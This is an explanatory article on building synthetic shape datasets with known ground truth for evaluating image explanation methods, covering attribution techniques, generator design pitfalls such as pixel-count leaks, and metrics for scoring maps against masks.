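# Synthetic and simple-shape datasets for testing explanation methods

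## Why explanation methods need tests with a known answer

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Training adjusts the network's internal weights on labelled examples until the scores are mostly right. There can be millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why one picture got a high score and another a low one. Explanation methods are meant to provide the reason. For images, they usually produce an attribution map, which gives every pixel a number for its importance to one prediction. This map is also called a saliency map or a heatmap, because software normally shows it as a coloured layer over the picture.

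Nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary photograph would look like. Researchers therefore also test explanation methods on artificial images, often a few circles, squares or crosses on a plain background, where they have decided in advance what determines the label. They can then compare each map with a ground-truth explanation, which they take as correct because of how they built the data or the network.

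### How the main methods work

The network gives the image $x$ a score $f(x)$ for one class, and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. The simplest map is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly. It describes only how the score behaves for images very close to $x$. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) point out in *Right for the Right Reasons* that gradients can be small everywhere when the image lies far from the boundary between two classes. Two common variants are SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value.

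Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, a neutral image that is often all zeros, to the real image:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These values sum over all pixels to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the two scores. A pixel with the same value in both images gets exactly zero, so with a black reference input, every black pixel in the picture gets zero.

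Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides what it receives among the units that fed it, under a rule designed to keep the total constant.

Class activation maps (CAMs) use the internal outputs of a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. Each filter produces a coarse grid $A^k$ recording where its pattern appears in the image. The map for class $c$ is a weighted sum of these grids, $\text{ReLU}(\sum_k w_k^c A^k)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Grad-CAM takes the weights from gradients, and Score-CAM takes them from the network's responses to masked images. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give 7×7 or 14×14 as typical grid sizes for a 224×224-pixel image, so software has to enlarge them to match the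 image. Each cell of a 7×7 grid covers 32×32 pixels, which can contain an entire small drawn shape.

Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes, without looking inside the network. LIME divides the image into segments, blanks out random selections of them and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The coefficients of that model are the explanation. SHAP also removes segments, but it assigns each one its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages how much the segment adds to the score over the possible combinations of the others. RISE applies many random masks to the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score for the masked image.

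### The disagreement problem

Two explanation methods applied to the same prediction of the same network often produce different maps. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 said they almost always used several methods on one prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. They also measured the disagreement on ResNet-18, a standard network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, where 1 means that two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

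LIME and KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, correlated at 0.90 in the same work. This is weaker evidence for the perturbation methods than it looks, because both blank out segments, and the 0.90 comes from ranking segments while the 0.001 comes from ranking single pixels. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

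Newer work shows the same pattern within single families of methods. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on malaria diagnosis from images, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM differed over large connected regions, which is hard to attribute to random noise. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), the plain gradient correlated at −0.35 with Integrated Gradients in one comparison, while Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient ranked the inputs similarly. The researchers add that agreement between two related methods does not show that either is right.

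Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that explanation methods compute different quantities, so there is usually no answer to which one is correct. A small example supports this. Suppose a network's score is three times the brightness of one pixel, and that pixel is black. The gradient is 3, while Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a black reference input are both 0. None of these is a mistake, because the gradient measures how the score would change if the pixel became brighter, and the other two measure what its current brightness contributes.

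Someone who shows a doctor an attribution map is making a claim about which parts of the image the network relied on, not just reporting a partial derivative, and that claim can be false. Attribution methods define importance differently, but a pixel that can never change the output should get zero under any of these definitions. An image containing an object that the network demonstrably ignores is therefore a fair test for all of them.

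### Why photographs do not settle it

The right map for a photograph of a bird may highlight the background instead of the bird. Domeniconi and colleagues explain that if a species appears in the training photographs only among trees, the network may be using the trees. Their other example is an X-ray classifier trained on images in which every tumour is accompanied by a small cross printed at the bottom. The network can learn to look for the cross, which is a shortcut, an unintended feature that predicts the label. A map that highlights the cross then correctly shows what the network uses, but a doctor who expects to see the tumour would mark it wrong. The same doctor would approve of a map that highlighted the tumour, and would keep trusting a classifier that had learned nothing about tumours.

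Human judgement rewards maps that look plausible. In its online catalogue of evaluation metrics, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, treats comparison with human annotations as a measure of plausibility, and treats only data with a rationale fixed by construction as able to measure fidelity to the model. A hand-drawn outline also has to serve as the correct answer for every network trained on the task, even though networks differ. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps for networks of several architectures that modelled judgements of image authenticity. The maps correlated only moderately between architectures, and much more strongly within the same architecture. If that difference reflects what the networks had learned, no single outline could have been correct for all of them.

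The other common substitute, which doesn't involve people, is to delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and check whether the class score falls. But deleting a pixel means replacing it with something else, usually a uniform colour. A bird with a grey rectangle for a head is unlike anything in the training set. The score may fall because the head is gone or because the network has never seen such a rectangle, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone. For this reason, Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, regard such scores as unreliable for images. LIME, SHAP and RISE depend on the same kind of removal, so a deletion test comes close to evaluating them with their own procedure. Some masking scores also have a more basic fault, since Domeniconi and colleagues got good results on one of them from a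 map that was the same almost everywhere.

Images drawn by a program avoid much of this difficulty. A program that drew a circle on a plain background can redraw the picture without the circle, leaving no hole to fill. If the training set also contained pictures without a circle, the new picture will resemble ones the network was trained on. Changing the input in a controlled way to see how the output responds is called an intervention.

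### Two kinds of ground truth

Even with drawn images, "the correct explanation" can mean two things. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish data ground truth from model ground truth. Data ground truth consists of the features that determine the label or are statistically associated with it. Model ground truth consists of the features that influence the output of the network being examined, whether or not it learned what its designers intended. In the X-ray example, the tumour and the cross both belong to the data ground truth because both are associated with the label, but only the cross belongs to the model ground truth.

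Ross and colleagues built a dataset that makes the gap easy to see. Its images are 5×5 pixels, use four possible colours, and fall into two classes. In class 1, the four corner pixels all have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. Either rule alone sorts the images perfectly, so the data ground truth is seven of the 25 pixels. When the researchers trained a small network on these images, both LIME and the gradient highlighted the corners. Retraining from new random starting weights gave the same result each time.

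If the network used only the corners, its model ground truth is those four pixels. A map that marks exactly those four explains the network perfectly but finds only four of the seven pixels in the data ground truth. A map that marks only the three top-row pixels would be worthless as an explanation of the network, but a metric that checks only whether the marked pixels lie inside the data ground truth would give it the maximum score.

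Ross and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty on large gradients at the corners, and it switched to the top-row rule. Because the images and labels were unchanged, the data ground truth stayed the same, but the model ground truth moved to entirely different pixels.

This example is circular, because the evidence that the network used the corners comes from LIME and gradients, the sort of method that such a dataset is supposed to test. Recolouring the corners and recording the change in the output would have given more direct evidence. The same paper has better independent evidence for a second dataset, Decoy MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images and is random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test, while a network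 trained on the plain digits reached 96% in the test, so the first network clearly relied on the square. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' review lists the shape of the digit as the ground truth for this dataset. By that standard, a map highlighting the grey square would fail for the network that Ross and colleagues trained, just as the map of the printed cross fails with the doctor.

According to DFKI, the two kinds of ground truth are usually linked by the assumption that an accurate network must be using the intended features. The 5×5 images show why this assumption can fail. Either of two features is enough to classify them, so perfect accuracy is no evidence of which one the network uses.

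### From a sine formula to sixteen image tests

The idea of checking an explanation against a known answer did not begin with images. Cortez and Embrechts (2011), in *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*, generated a table of 1,000 rows with three input columns and computed the target as

$$y = 0.7\sin\left(\frac{\pi x_1}{2000}\right) + 0.3\sin\left(\frac{\pi x_2}{2000}\right)$$

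In one synthetic table with three inputs, the first has about 70% of the influence, the second has the rest and the third has none. Researchers trained neural networks on the table until the error rounded to zero, then checked whether various measures of importance ranked the inputs in that order and gave the third a zero. An older procedure, which varied one input while holding the others at their averages, succeeded when the target was a number but failed when the researchers had divided it into classes. Varying all three inputs together gave the right order in all but four cases. Their 2013 journal article, *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques*, extended the experiments to four types of model and ten synthetic datasets.

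A known answer of this sort applies to the table as a whole. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* that it does not determine the correct answer for a single case. In a row where $x_1$ equals its average and $x_2$ does not, the whole difference from the prediction for an average row comes from $x_2$, even though its weight is only 0.3. An attribution map explains a single image, so testing it requires a known answer for that image.

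The 5×5 pictures of Ross and colleagues provide a test with a known answer, although the paper was mainly about training networks to use better reasons. It also contains an early case of researchers comparing two explanation methods against features a network was known to use. They combined measurements of iris flowers with unrelated measurements from breast cancer patients so that either set helped to predict the label. Removing the iris columns from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the network was using them. The gradient identified these columns as important, but LIME found only one important feature, which came from the cancer data.

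By 2026, the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues listed sixteen proposals for images alone. Six use simple figures, five use more elaborate constructed objects or scenes, and five rearrange real images, mostly as mosaics. DFKI's list, which also covers tables and other kinds of data, contains fifty works. Most of the sixteen were published without any analysis of earlier proposals, and their results differ on which explanation method is best. In twelve of them, the answer comes from the design of the task. One element decides the class, so the explanation map should highlight that element. Only FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds, gets its answer by removing parts of the image and recording how the trained network's output changes.

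## How a dataset of drawn shapes is made

A program called a generator draws the images, assigns the labels and writes out the ground truth, usually as a mask that marks each pixel as relevant or irrelevant. The program sets the position of each shape, so no annotator has to outline anything. But a poorly designed generator can also leave unintended clues to the label in the images, and a network may learn those clues instead of the feature in the mask.

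### The DIANNA circles and triangles

One of the simplest examples is Netherlands eScience Center's *Simple Geometric Shapes* (2021), a set of 10,000 greyscale images of 64×64 pixels. Half show a circle and half a triangle. The centre made it for DIANNA, a Python package that gives scientists a common interface to LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP. According to DIANNA's project page, *Deep Insight And Neural Network Analysis*, the shapes vary in size and orientation. The background is uniform within each image, but its grey level varies between images.

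Each image comes with a label, but the published description mentions no masks, so anyone who wants to score attribution maps has to make the masks. This is easy on a uniform background, since every pixel that differs from the background belongs to the shape.

The developers wanted images simple enough for people outside AI to judge an explanation at a glance. In *DIANNA*, Ranguelova, Meijer and colleagues (2022) consider MNIST, the usual toy dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes, too complex for this purpose. They also criticize the literature for confusing what a person sees in a picture with what the explanation method found. The Netherlands eScience Center also released a network trained on the images, *ONNX model trained on the Simple geometric dataset* (2022). Its file is 277 kB, enough for at most about 70,000 weights at four bytes each.

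DIANNA's tutorial *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Model to Recognize Geometric Shapes using KernelSHAP* applies KernelSHAP to this network. It divides one image of a triangle into about 200 segments and runs the network 2,000 times with different segments hidden. A sharp corner counts against "circle", and the tutorial concludes that the network recognises the shape by checking for a sharp angle, which it says agrees with human perception of the image. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single image and the tutorial doesn't blunt the corner to see whether the prediction changes. Ranguelova and colleagues had also warned against using agreement with human perception as support.

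*Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (2024) used a network trained on the same dataset to study whether explanations change gradually when the image does. Its test images include 100 triangles turned step by step through 120 degrees, after which an equilateral triangle looks as it did at the start. In another series, triangles and circles fade into the background, and in a third, a triangle turns into a circle. These tests require a generator that can change one property at a time, but they don't require a mask.

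### From a class to a finished picture

A generator for circles and triangles can begin by choosing the class of each image. Equal numbers of each class are safest, because a network that doesn't use the image then gets only half the answers right. If three quarters of the images were circles, a network that labeled every image "circle" would be 75% accurate, even though no pixel would be relevant to its output.

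The generator then samples everything else: position, size, rotation, the grey level of the shape and the background. If $y$ is the label and $z$ stands for these other variables, the aim is

$$p(z \mid y) = p(z),$$

which means that $z$ has the same distribution for circles as for triangles. A variable that breaks this rule can become a shortcut. If the circles lay further to the left on average, a network could sort many images by position instead of shape.

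A large shape has less room to move within the image than a small one. If the generator puts each shape anywhere it fits, large shapes end up closer to the middle, so classes that differ in size also differ in position. Drawing the centres for both classes from the same range, narrow enough for the largest shape to fit, prevents this.

Rotating a circle doesn't change it, but triangles that all stand upright share a horizontal edge, and a network can learn to look for that edge alone. Rotating the triangles randomly prevents this. In one dataset from *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), however, the classes are triangles pointing up and triangles pointing down, so the generator can't randomise rotation freely. Which variables must be independent of the label depends on what the network is supposed to learn.

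Grey levels follow the same rule, but the shape must also be visible. A generator can reject any pair of greys that are too similar and pick another, provided it applies the same limit to both classes. It should also make shapes darker than the background as often as lighter, unless the contrast is meant to help distinguish the classes.

To draw a circle with centre $(a,b)$ and radius $r$, the program colours each pixel $(u,v)$ for which $(u-a)^2+(v-b)^2 \le r^2$. For a triangle, it colours the pixels that lie on the inner side of all three edges. The coloured pixels also form the mask of the whole shape. A function in scikit-image, a Python library for image processing, draws random shapes and returns each shape's type and the coordinates of the rectangle around it. The rectangle is a poor substitute for a mask, because a circle fills 79% of it and a triangle never fills more than half.

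The program should draw the edges of both classes in the same way. If it draws circles with hard edges but blurs the triangles slightly when it rotates them, a model could use the blur to tell the classes apart. The dataset *geometric shapes* draws its circle as a polygon with 100 sides. At a radius of 20 pixels, this polygon would differ from a true circle by at most a hundredth of a pixel. A generator that draws every shape as a polygon can use one routine for all of them, so any smoothing will affect all classes alike.

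The background also comes from the same distribution for both classes, so it does not predict the label on its own. Background pixels can still be useful to a network if neighbouring pixels share noise.

Finally, the generator saves each image with its label and mask, and divides the images into sets for training and testing. *geometric shapes* uses 70% for training, 10% for validation (checking progress during training) and 20% for the final test. Repeated images can undermine this split, because a network could recognise test images it had already seen in training. With seven whole-number radii and 441 possible centres, there are only 3,087 different circles, so a set of 5,000 must repeat some unless the grey levels vary.

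### A leak through the pixel count

Even if the generator samples each variable independently of the label, other properties of the image, such as the shape's area, can still leak the label. Suppose the generator draws a radius $r$ uniformly between 10 and 20 pixels for both classes, then draws either a circle of that radius or the equilateral triangle that just fits inside it. The circle covers $\pi r^2 \approx 3.14r^2$ pixels, and the triangle covers $\tfrac{3\sqrt{3}}{4}r^2 \approx 1.30r^2$. The circles range from 314 to 1,257 pixels and the triangles from 130 to 520.

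A rule that classifies every shape of more than 520 pixels as a circle and everything else as a triangle gets all the triangles right. It gets a circle right if the radius is above $\sqrt{520/3.14} \approx 12.9$, which is true of 71% of the circles. Its overall accuracy is about 86%, although it uses no information about shape. No other rule based on the pixel count does better, because between 314 and 520 pixels triangles are about one and a half times as common as circles.

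The radius is independent of the label here, so checking the generator's settings would not reveal the leak. Someone would have to measure the finished pictures to find it. *Descriptor Not A DAtabase of Synthetic Shapes Benchmarking Dataset NADA SynShapes* describes a collection of more than a million drawn shapes that comes with the drawing parameters of every image and the correlation matrix used to generate them. Such records are valuable, but in this example they would show no correlation between radius and label.

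A network trained on these images can do better than 86% by using the outlines, but it may still use the pixel count for the many images where that is enough. When it does, a pixel at the tip of the triangle matters no more than one in the middle, so a correct map would mark the shape evenly. That map would match a mask of the whole shape, but a test that used a mask of the corners would wrongly count it as an error.

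The generator can remove this leak by sampling the area $A$ first. It then draws circles with radius $\sqrt{A/3.14}$ and inscribes triangles in circles of radius $\sqrt{A/1.30}$, which is about 1.56 times as large. For areas between 200 and 600 pixels, the drawn circles have radii of 8 to 14 pixels, and the circles around the triangles have radii of 12 to 21.5 pixels. If every centre is at least 22 pixels from the edge of a 64×64 image, its position can vary by 20 pixels in each direction. The pixel count then has the same distribution in both classes, apart from rounding, so a rule based on it does no better than chance.

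Matching the areas, however, increases the difference in outline length. At equal area, an equilateral triangle's outline is 29% longer than a circle's. A threshold on outline length would have classified 67% of the images correctly in the original design, but classifies about 80% when areas are spread evenly between 200 and 600 pixels. No choice of sizes can match both area and outline length, because a circle has the shortest outline of any shape with the same area.

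The squared length of the outline divided by the area separates the two shapes at any size, since it is 12.6 for every circle and 20.8 for every equilateral triangle. A network that used this ratio would be using shape, but a network might use only the outline length. A second set of test images, with outline lengths matched between the shapes, would help to show which one it uses, because a rule based on length alone would fail on them.

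The published descriptions of the DIANNA images don't give the range of sizes for each class, so they don't show whether this leak is present. Counting the pixels that differ from the background in each of the 10,000 images would show whether it is.

### Which pixels are the correct answer

Even if a generator has no leaks, its mask for a single triangle could cover at least three different regions. For an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle of radius 20 pixels, the whole triangle covers 520 pixels, an outline one pixel thick covers about 104, and the part within five pixels of one corner covers about 13.

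The correct answer for a triangle could be the whole shape, its outline or one corner, and each choice is defensible. Erasing the whole triangle removes everything that shows its class, but a hollow triangle is still a triangle, which favours the outline. When the only alternative is a circle, one sharp corner is enough to identify the triangle. If the corner is the correct answer, about 97% of the pixels marked by a map of the whole triangle are wrong. A perfect map of the corner covers less than 3% of the correct pixels if the answer is the whole triangle.

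*Machine Learning from Explanations* uses small masks. In its second dataset, a fox has a triangular head, a cat has a circular one, and both have rectangular bodies. The mask for the fox marks a vertex of the head, and the mask for the cat marks an arc. The paper states that an explanation "does not have to highlight the entire head", only a feature that is enough to tell the animals apart. But the fox's head has three vertices, and if a network relied on an unmarked one, a correct map of that network would get no credit.

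In the same paper's dataset of upward and downward triangles, the mask covers the vertex and part of the base, because the class depends on which is higher. A person might reasonably explain the answer this way, but a network might need less. If the triangles are always lighter than the background, a short stretch of the base is enough, because the area just above it is lighter than the area just below only when the triangle points up.

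These masks are all data ground truth, and they differ in how much of the useful information they include. A tester could check whether a trained network uses the corners by blunting them, but would have to blunt all three, because the output of a network that can use any corner may not change when only one is blunted.

### Tjoa and Guan's drawn cells

Tjoa and Guan (*Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020) tried to include both the object and its distinguishing parts in one ground truth. Their generator draws simplified biological cells in ten classes. Three classes have round cells, one plain, one with a bar across it and one with a plus sign. Three have rectangular cells that differ in the dominant colour of their borders. Another three have round cells with one, three or eight tails, and the last class has no cell. The cells appear on three types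 of background, one of them dark.

To draw a plain cell, the program computes each pixel's distance from the centre and adds noise to make the outline slightly irregular. Pixels in a band at the rim become the border, and those further in become the body. The program then rotates the cell and moves it into place. Because it builds the cell part by part, it can write a separate value for each part into the ground truth. Background pixels get 0, ordinary parts of the cell get 0.4, and parts that distinguish the class get 0.9.

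The program assigns the values, but people decided which parts should get them. Tjoa and Guan call their heatmaps objective and unambiguous, but also concede that this choice is "subject to human judgment" and that there may be no unique way to make it, so they let users edit the heatmaps.

The plain round cell is hard to annotate because it differs from the barred cell in having no bar, and a missing bar has no pixels to mark. The generator assigns 0.9 to the border instead. The border helps distinguish a round cell from a rectangular one, but not from the barred cell, which has the same border. Images in the class without a cell have no border to mark either.

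The value given to the cell body also affected the results. Tjoa and Guan trained three standard networks to average accuracies between 95% and 99%, then compared the output of eight explanation methods with the ground-truth heatmaps. Most methods left the inside of the cell blank, and many marked only the edges. Under the chosen ground truth, these blank areas counted as a large number of missed pixels. The methods may be at fault, or the networks may have responded mostly to edges, in which case a blank interior was correct. Recolouring the cell bodies would have helped to show which was true. Tjoa and Guan recommend telling users whether locating an object counts as part of explaining its class.

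### Background, position and number of objects

A flat black background is the simplest to draw, but it gives some explanation methods an unfair advantage. Input × Gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference input, assign zero to the whole background however the network uses it. LIME and SHAP also give the background scores at or close to zero if they fill hidden segments with black, because hiding the background then doesn't change the image. These methods can therefore keep their maps inside the shape even for an untrained network. RISE differs slightly because it gives an irrelevant region the average score of the masked images instead of zero.

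A small example shows how much the reference input can matter. Suppose a network detects a white circle (pixel value 1) on black (value 0) by adding up the pixels inside the circle's place and subtracting those outside it:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i\in\text{inside}}x_i-\sum_{i\in\text{outside}}x_i$$

With a black reference input, Integrated Gradients gives 1 to every pixel inside the circle and 0 to every pixel outside. With a white reference input, it gives 0 to the inside pixels and 1 to the outside pixels, even though the image and the network are the same. Both maps are correct for their reference inputs, since the network's output depends on the inside being white and the outside being black. If the maps were scored against a mask of the circle, the first would get a perfect score and the second would get zero.

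Some published tests use black backgrounds, such as seneca-img, a generator of simple classifiers with matching images that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues include in their review. A black reference input works less well with DIANNA's varying grey backgrounds, because most of the background differs from it and can receive importance. Testers also have to check which brightness zero represents, because software often subtracts an average brightness from the images before they reach the network, which makes zero a medium grey.

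Tjoa and Guan found that DeepLIFT, which also compares the image with a reference input, filtered out much of the background noise in their images. In earlier tests, DeepLIFT had returned large parts of the input, and Tjoa and Guan suggest that the result may depend on the dataset. Their dark background could partly explain the difference, but their scores average over all three backgrounds, so they don't show its effect separately.

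Perturbation methods that hide parts of an image with a fill colour can add new shapes when that colour doesn't match the background. A black patch on a grey background has edges and corners, which may raise the triangle score of a network that relies on sharp angles. DIANNA's KernelSHAP function lets the user choose the fill colour. If it matches a flat background, patches over the background are invisible, but a patch over part of a circle can still give the circle corners.

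No single colour blends into a textured background. *TeXture Under eXplainable Insights* (2025), from the Universitat de les Illes Balears, puts crosses, squares and circles on line patterns or wood, and other testers have used crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. Textures have their own edges, so an edge filter alone can no longer pick out the shape, and LIME's segments may cross the shape's border. Photographs make the test more closely resemble ordinary use, but they also contain objects that the generator did not place. Some of those may resemble a circle or a triangle, which makes it harder to be sure that the mask is complete.

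Fixed positions make the data easier to analyse, because each pixel has the same role in every image, but they also let one unchanging map do well on the whole dataset. Random positions prevent this. BlockMNIST, another dataset in the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, varies position in a simple way by stacking a digit and an uninformative block in random order, so the digit may be in either half. But small images with shapes in random places are hard for class activation maps. A network that reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7×7 grid would reduce a 64-pixel image to 2×2, far too coarse to outline a triangle.

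If an image has only one shape on a flat background, any method that finds the foreground will look successful. Adding shapes that don't affect the label provides distractors, which test whether the method can identify the relevant shape. The generator for a toy experiment in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) picks each shape's colour independently from seven options and places the shapes at random without overlap. Overlap would also make the mask ambiguous, since a shared pixel would belong to both shapes.

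Adding more shapes also reintroduces the pixel-count leak. If images of one class contain three distractors and a triangle, and images of the other contain only three distractors, a network can tell the classes apart by the number of shapes or their total area, without recognising a triangle. To prevent this, the second class needs a fourth distractor whose area follows the same distribution as the triangle's.

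## How an explanation is scored against the known answer

A score reduces the comparison between an attribution map and a mask to a single value. The choice of score matters because two common scores can rank the same two maps in opposite orders.

For example, take a 4×4-pixel picture whose mask is the left-hand column, so $K=4$ of the $N=16$ pixels are relevant. Map A gives 0.15 to each mask pixel and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other twelve. Map B gives 0.7 to the top mask pixel, 0.1 to each of the three second-column pixels beside the other mask pixels, and zero to the rest.

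### Mass, rank and overlap

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced two scores for a test built on questions about computer-drawn solids. If $R_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$ and $G$ is the set of mask pixels, relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total importance that lies inside the mask:

$$\text{mass}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}R_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i}$$

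Relevance rank accuracy takes the $K$ pixels with the highest importance, $T_K$, and measures the share of them that lies inside the mask:

$$\text{rank}=\frac{|T_K\cap G|}{K}$$

Map B has a higher mass accuracy than map A (0.7 versus 0.6) but a lower rank accuracy (0.25 versus 1.0). Map A's four highest pixels are exactly the mask, whereas only one of map B's four highest pixels is in it.

Mass accuracy doesn't measure how importance is distributed within the mask, so an explanation that puts all of it on one pixel there can get a full score. Rank accuracy uses only the order of the values, so a pixel with an importance of 0.7 can count no more than one with 0.1. The choice of score can also change how real methods rank. In a test that removes parts of drawn objects, LIME comes last on one score and first on another.

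Arras and colleagues designed both scores so that a map would not have to fill the whole object, because a network may use only part of it. Mass accuracy achieves this, but rank accuracy does so only partly because it always counts the $K$ highest-ranked pixels. If a map correctly marks one corner of a triangle and the mask covers the whole triangle, most of the $K$ pixels will be whichever ones the map happens to rank after that corner.

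Intersection over union (IoU) is older and comes from object detection. The tester picks a threshold, keeps the set $S$ of pixels above it, and divides the overlap with the mask by the combined area:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S\cup G|}$$

Map A scores 1.0 and map B scores 0.25 when the threshold is half of each map's highest value. Lowering map B's threshold to include the 0.1 pixels reduces its score to 1/7, because the three stray pixels enlarge the union without adding overlap. IoU is unaffected by differences between values on the same side of the threshold, and it gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object.

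### Scores from research on where people look

Testers of explanations have borrowed scores from research on predicting where people look in a picture, which also involves comparing maps. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed eight of these scores, including the four described here, in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*

Area under the curve (AUC) uses every possible threshold instead of one. At each threshold, the tester plots the share of mask pixels above it against the share of other pixels above it, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen mask pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen pixel outside the mask, with ties counting half:

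$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{K(N-K)}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\notin G}\left(\mathbf 1[R_i>R_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf 1[R_i=R_j]\right)$$

AUC depends only on the order of the pixels, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) points out. AUC can also be high for a poor map when the mask is small. For example, suppose the mask is the 13-pixel corner of a triangle in a 64×64 image, and a map ranks 200 background pixels above the corner and the rest below it. The AUC is 0.95, but the rank accuracy is zero.

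The next three scores treat the map and the mask as two ways of distributing a total of 1. The map becomes $P_i=R_i/\sum_j R_j$, and the mask becomes $Q_i=1/K$ inside and 0 outside. The similarity score adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel:

$$\text{SIM}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(P_i,Q_i)$$

Against a mask, SIM equals the mass accuracy minus the importance above $1/K$ on each mask pixel, summed over the mask pixels. Map A has no mask pixel above $1/K$, so its score stays at 0.6. Map B has one mask pixel that exceeds $1/K$ by 0.45, so its score falls from 0.7 to 0.25. SIM ignores how far the misplaced importance is from the mask.

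Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly the map's distribution accounts for the mask's, and lower values are better:

$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{i\in G}\frac1K\ln\frac{1/K}{P_i}$$

Map A gets 0.51, while map B gets infinity because three mask pixels have no importance. Software avoids infinite scores by adding a small constant to every pixel, but the score then depends heavily on the constant. Map B gets about 3.9 with a constant of 0.001 and about 9.1 with a constant of one millionth. Like SIM, KL doesn't depend on where the importance outside the mask lies. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ doesn't help, because the divergence is then infinite for any map with importance outside the mask, including map A.

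Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the only score here that uses distances between pixels. It treats importance as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to rearrange the map into the mask. If $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them,

$$\text{EMD}=\min_{f\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}d_{ij},\qquad \sum_j f_{ij}=P_i,\quad \sum_i f_{ij}=Q_j.$$

If distance is the total number of horizontal and vertical steps, map A scores 0.8. Map B scores 1.2, of which 0.3 comes from bringing in the stray pixels and 0.9 from spreading the excess down the column. Moving the stray pixels to the far right-hand column would raise map B's score to 1.8 and leave the other scores unchanged.

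EMD therefore gives only a small penalty to a class activation map whose blurred patch lies slightly to one side of a shape, or to a map that marks only part of the shape, because the importance has to move only a short distance. In an 8×8 example in *XAI-TRIS* (2023), it penalises missed pixels less than a score based on the top-ranked pixels does. But it gives an equally small penalty to a map that marks a distractor right next to the correct shape, which may be a serious error. Calculating EMD exactly also takes a lot of computing power, because a 224×224 image has about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels.

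The table adds a uniform map, which gives every pixel 1/16.

| Score | Better if | Map A | Map B | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | higher | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Rank accuracy | higher | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 on average, breaking ties at random |
| IoU, threshold at half the maximum | higher | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AUC | higher | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| SIM | higher | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
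| KL | lower | 0.51 | infinite | 1.39 |
| EMD | lower | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Map A does better than map B on six of the seven scores because all six improve when a map covers more of the mask. Map B could still be the better explanation. If the network's output depended only on the top pixel of the mask, map B would be close to correct and the mask would be too large.

How the tester prepares a map can matter as much as what is in it. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) took several models that predict where people look and converted each model's predictions into a separate map suited to each score. DeepGaze II, one of the strongest models in the comparison, scored 0.68 on SIM with a map made for SIM, but only 0.46 with a map made for AUC. AIM, a much weaker model, scored 0.56 with a map made for SIM, which beat DeepGaze II's AUC map. An explanation method can likewise lose a comparison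 because its values are on an unsuitable scale, even if it orders the pixels well.

### Negative values

All of these formulas except the order-based ones assume that importance is never negative. Many attribution methods give negative values to pixels that count against the class, which can make the mass formula meaningless. If the values inside the mask add up to 0.6 and those outside to −0.5, the total is 0.1 and the "share" inside the mask is 6.

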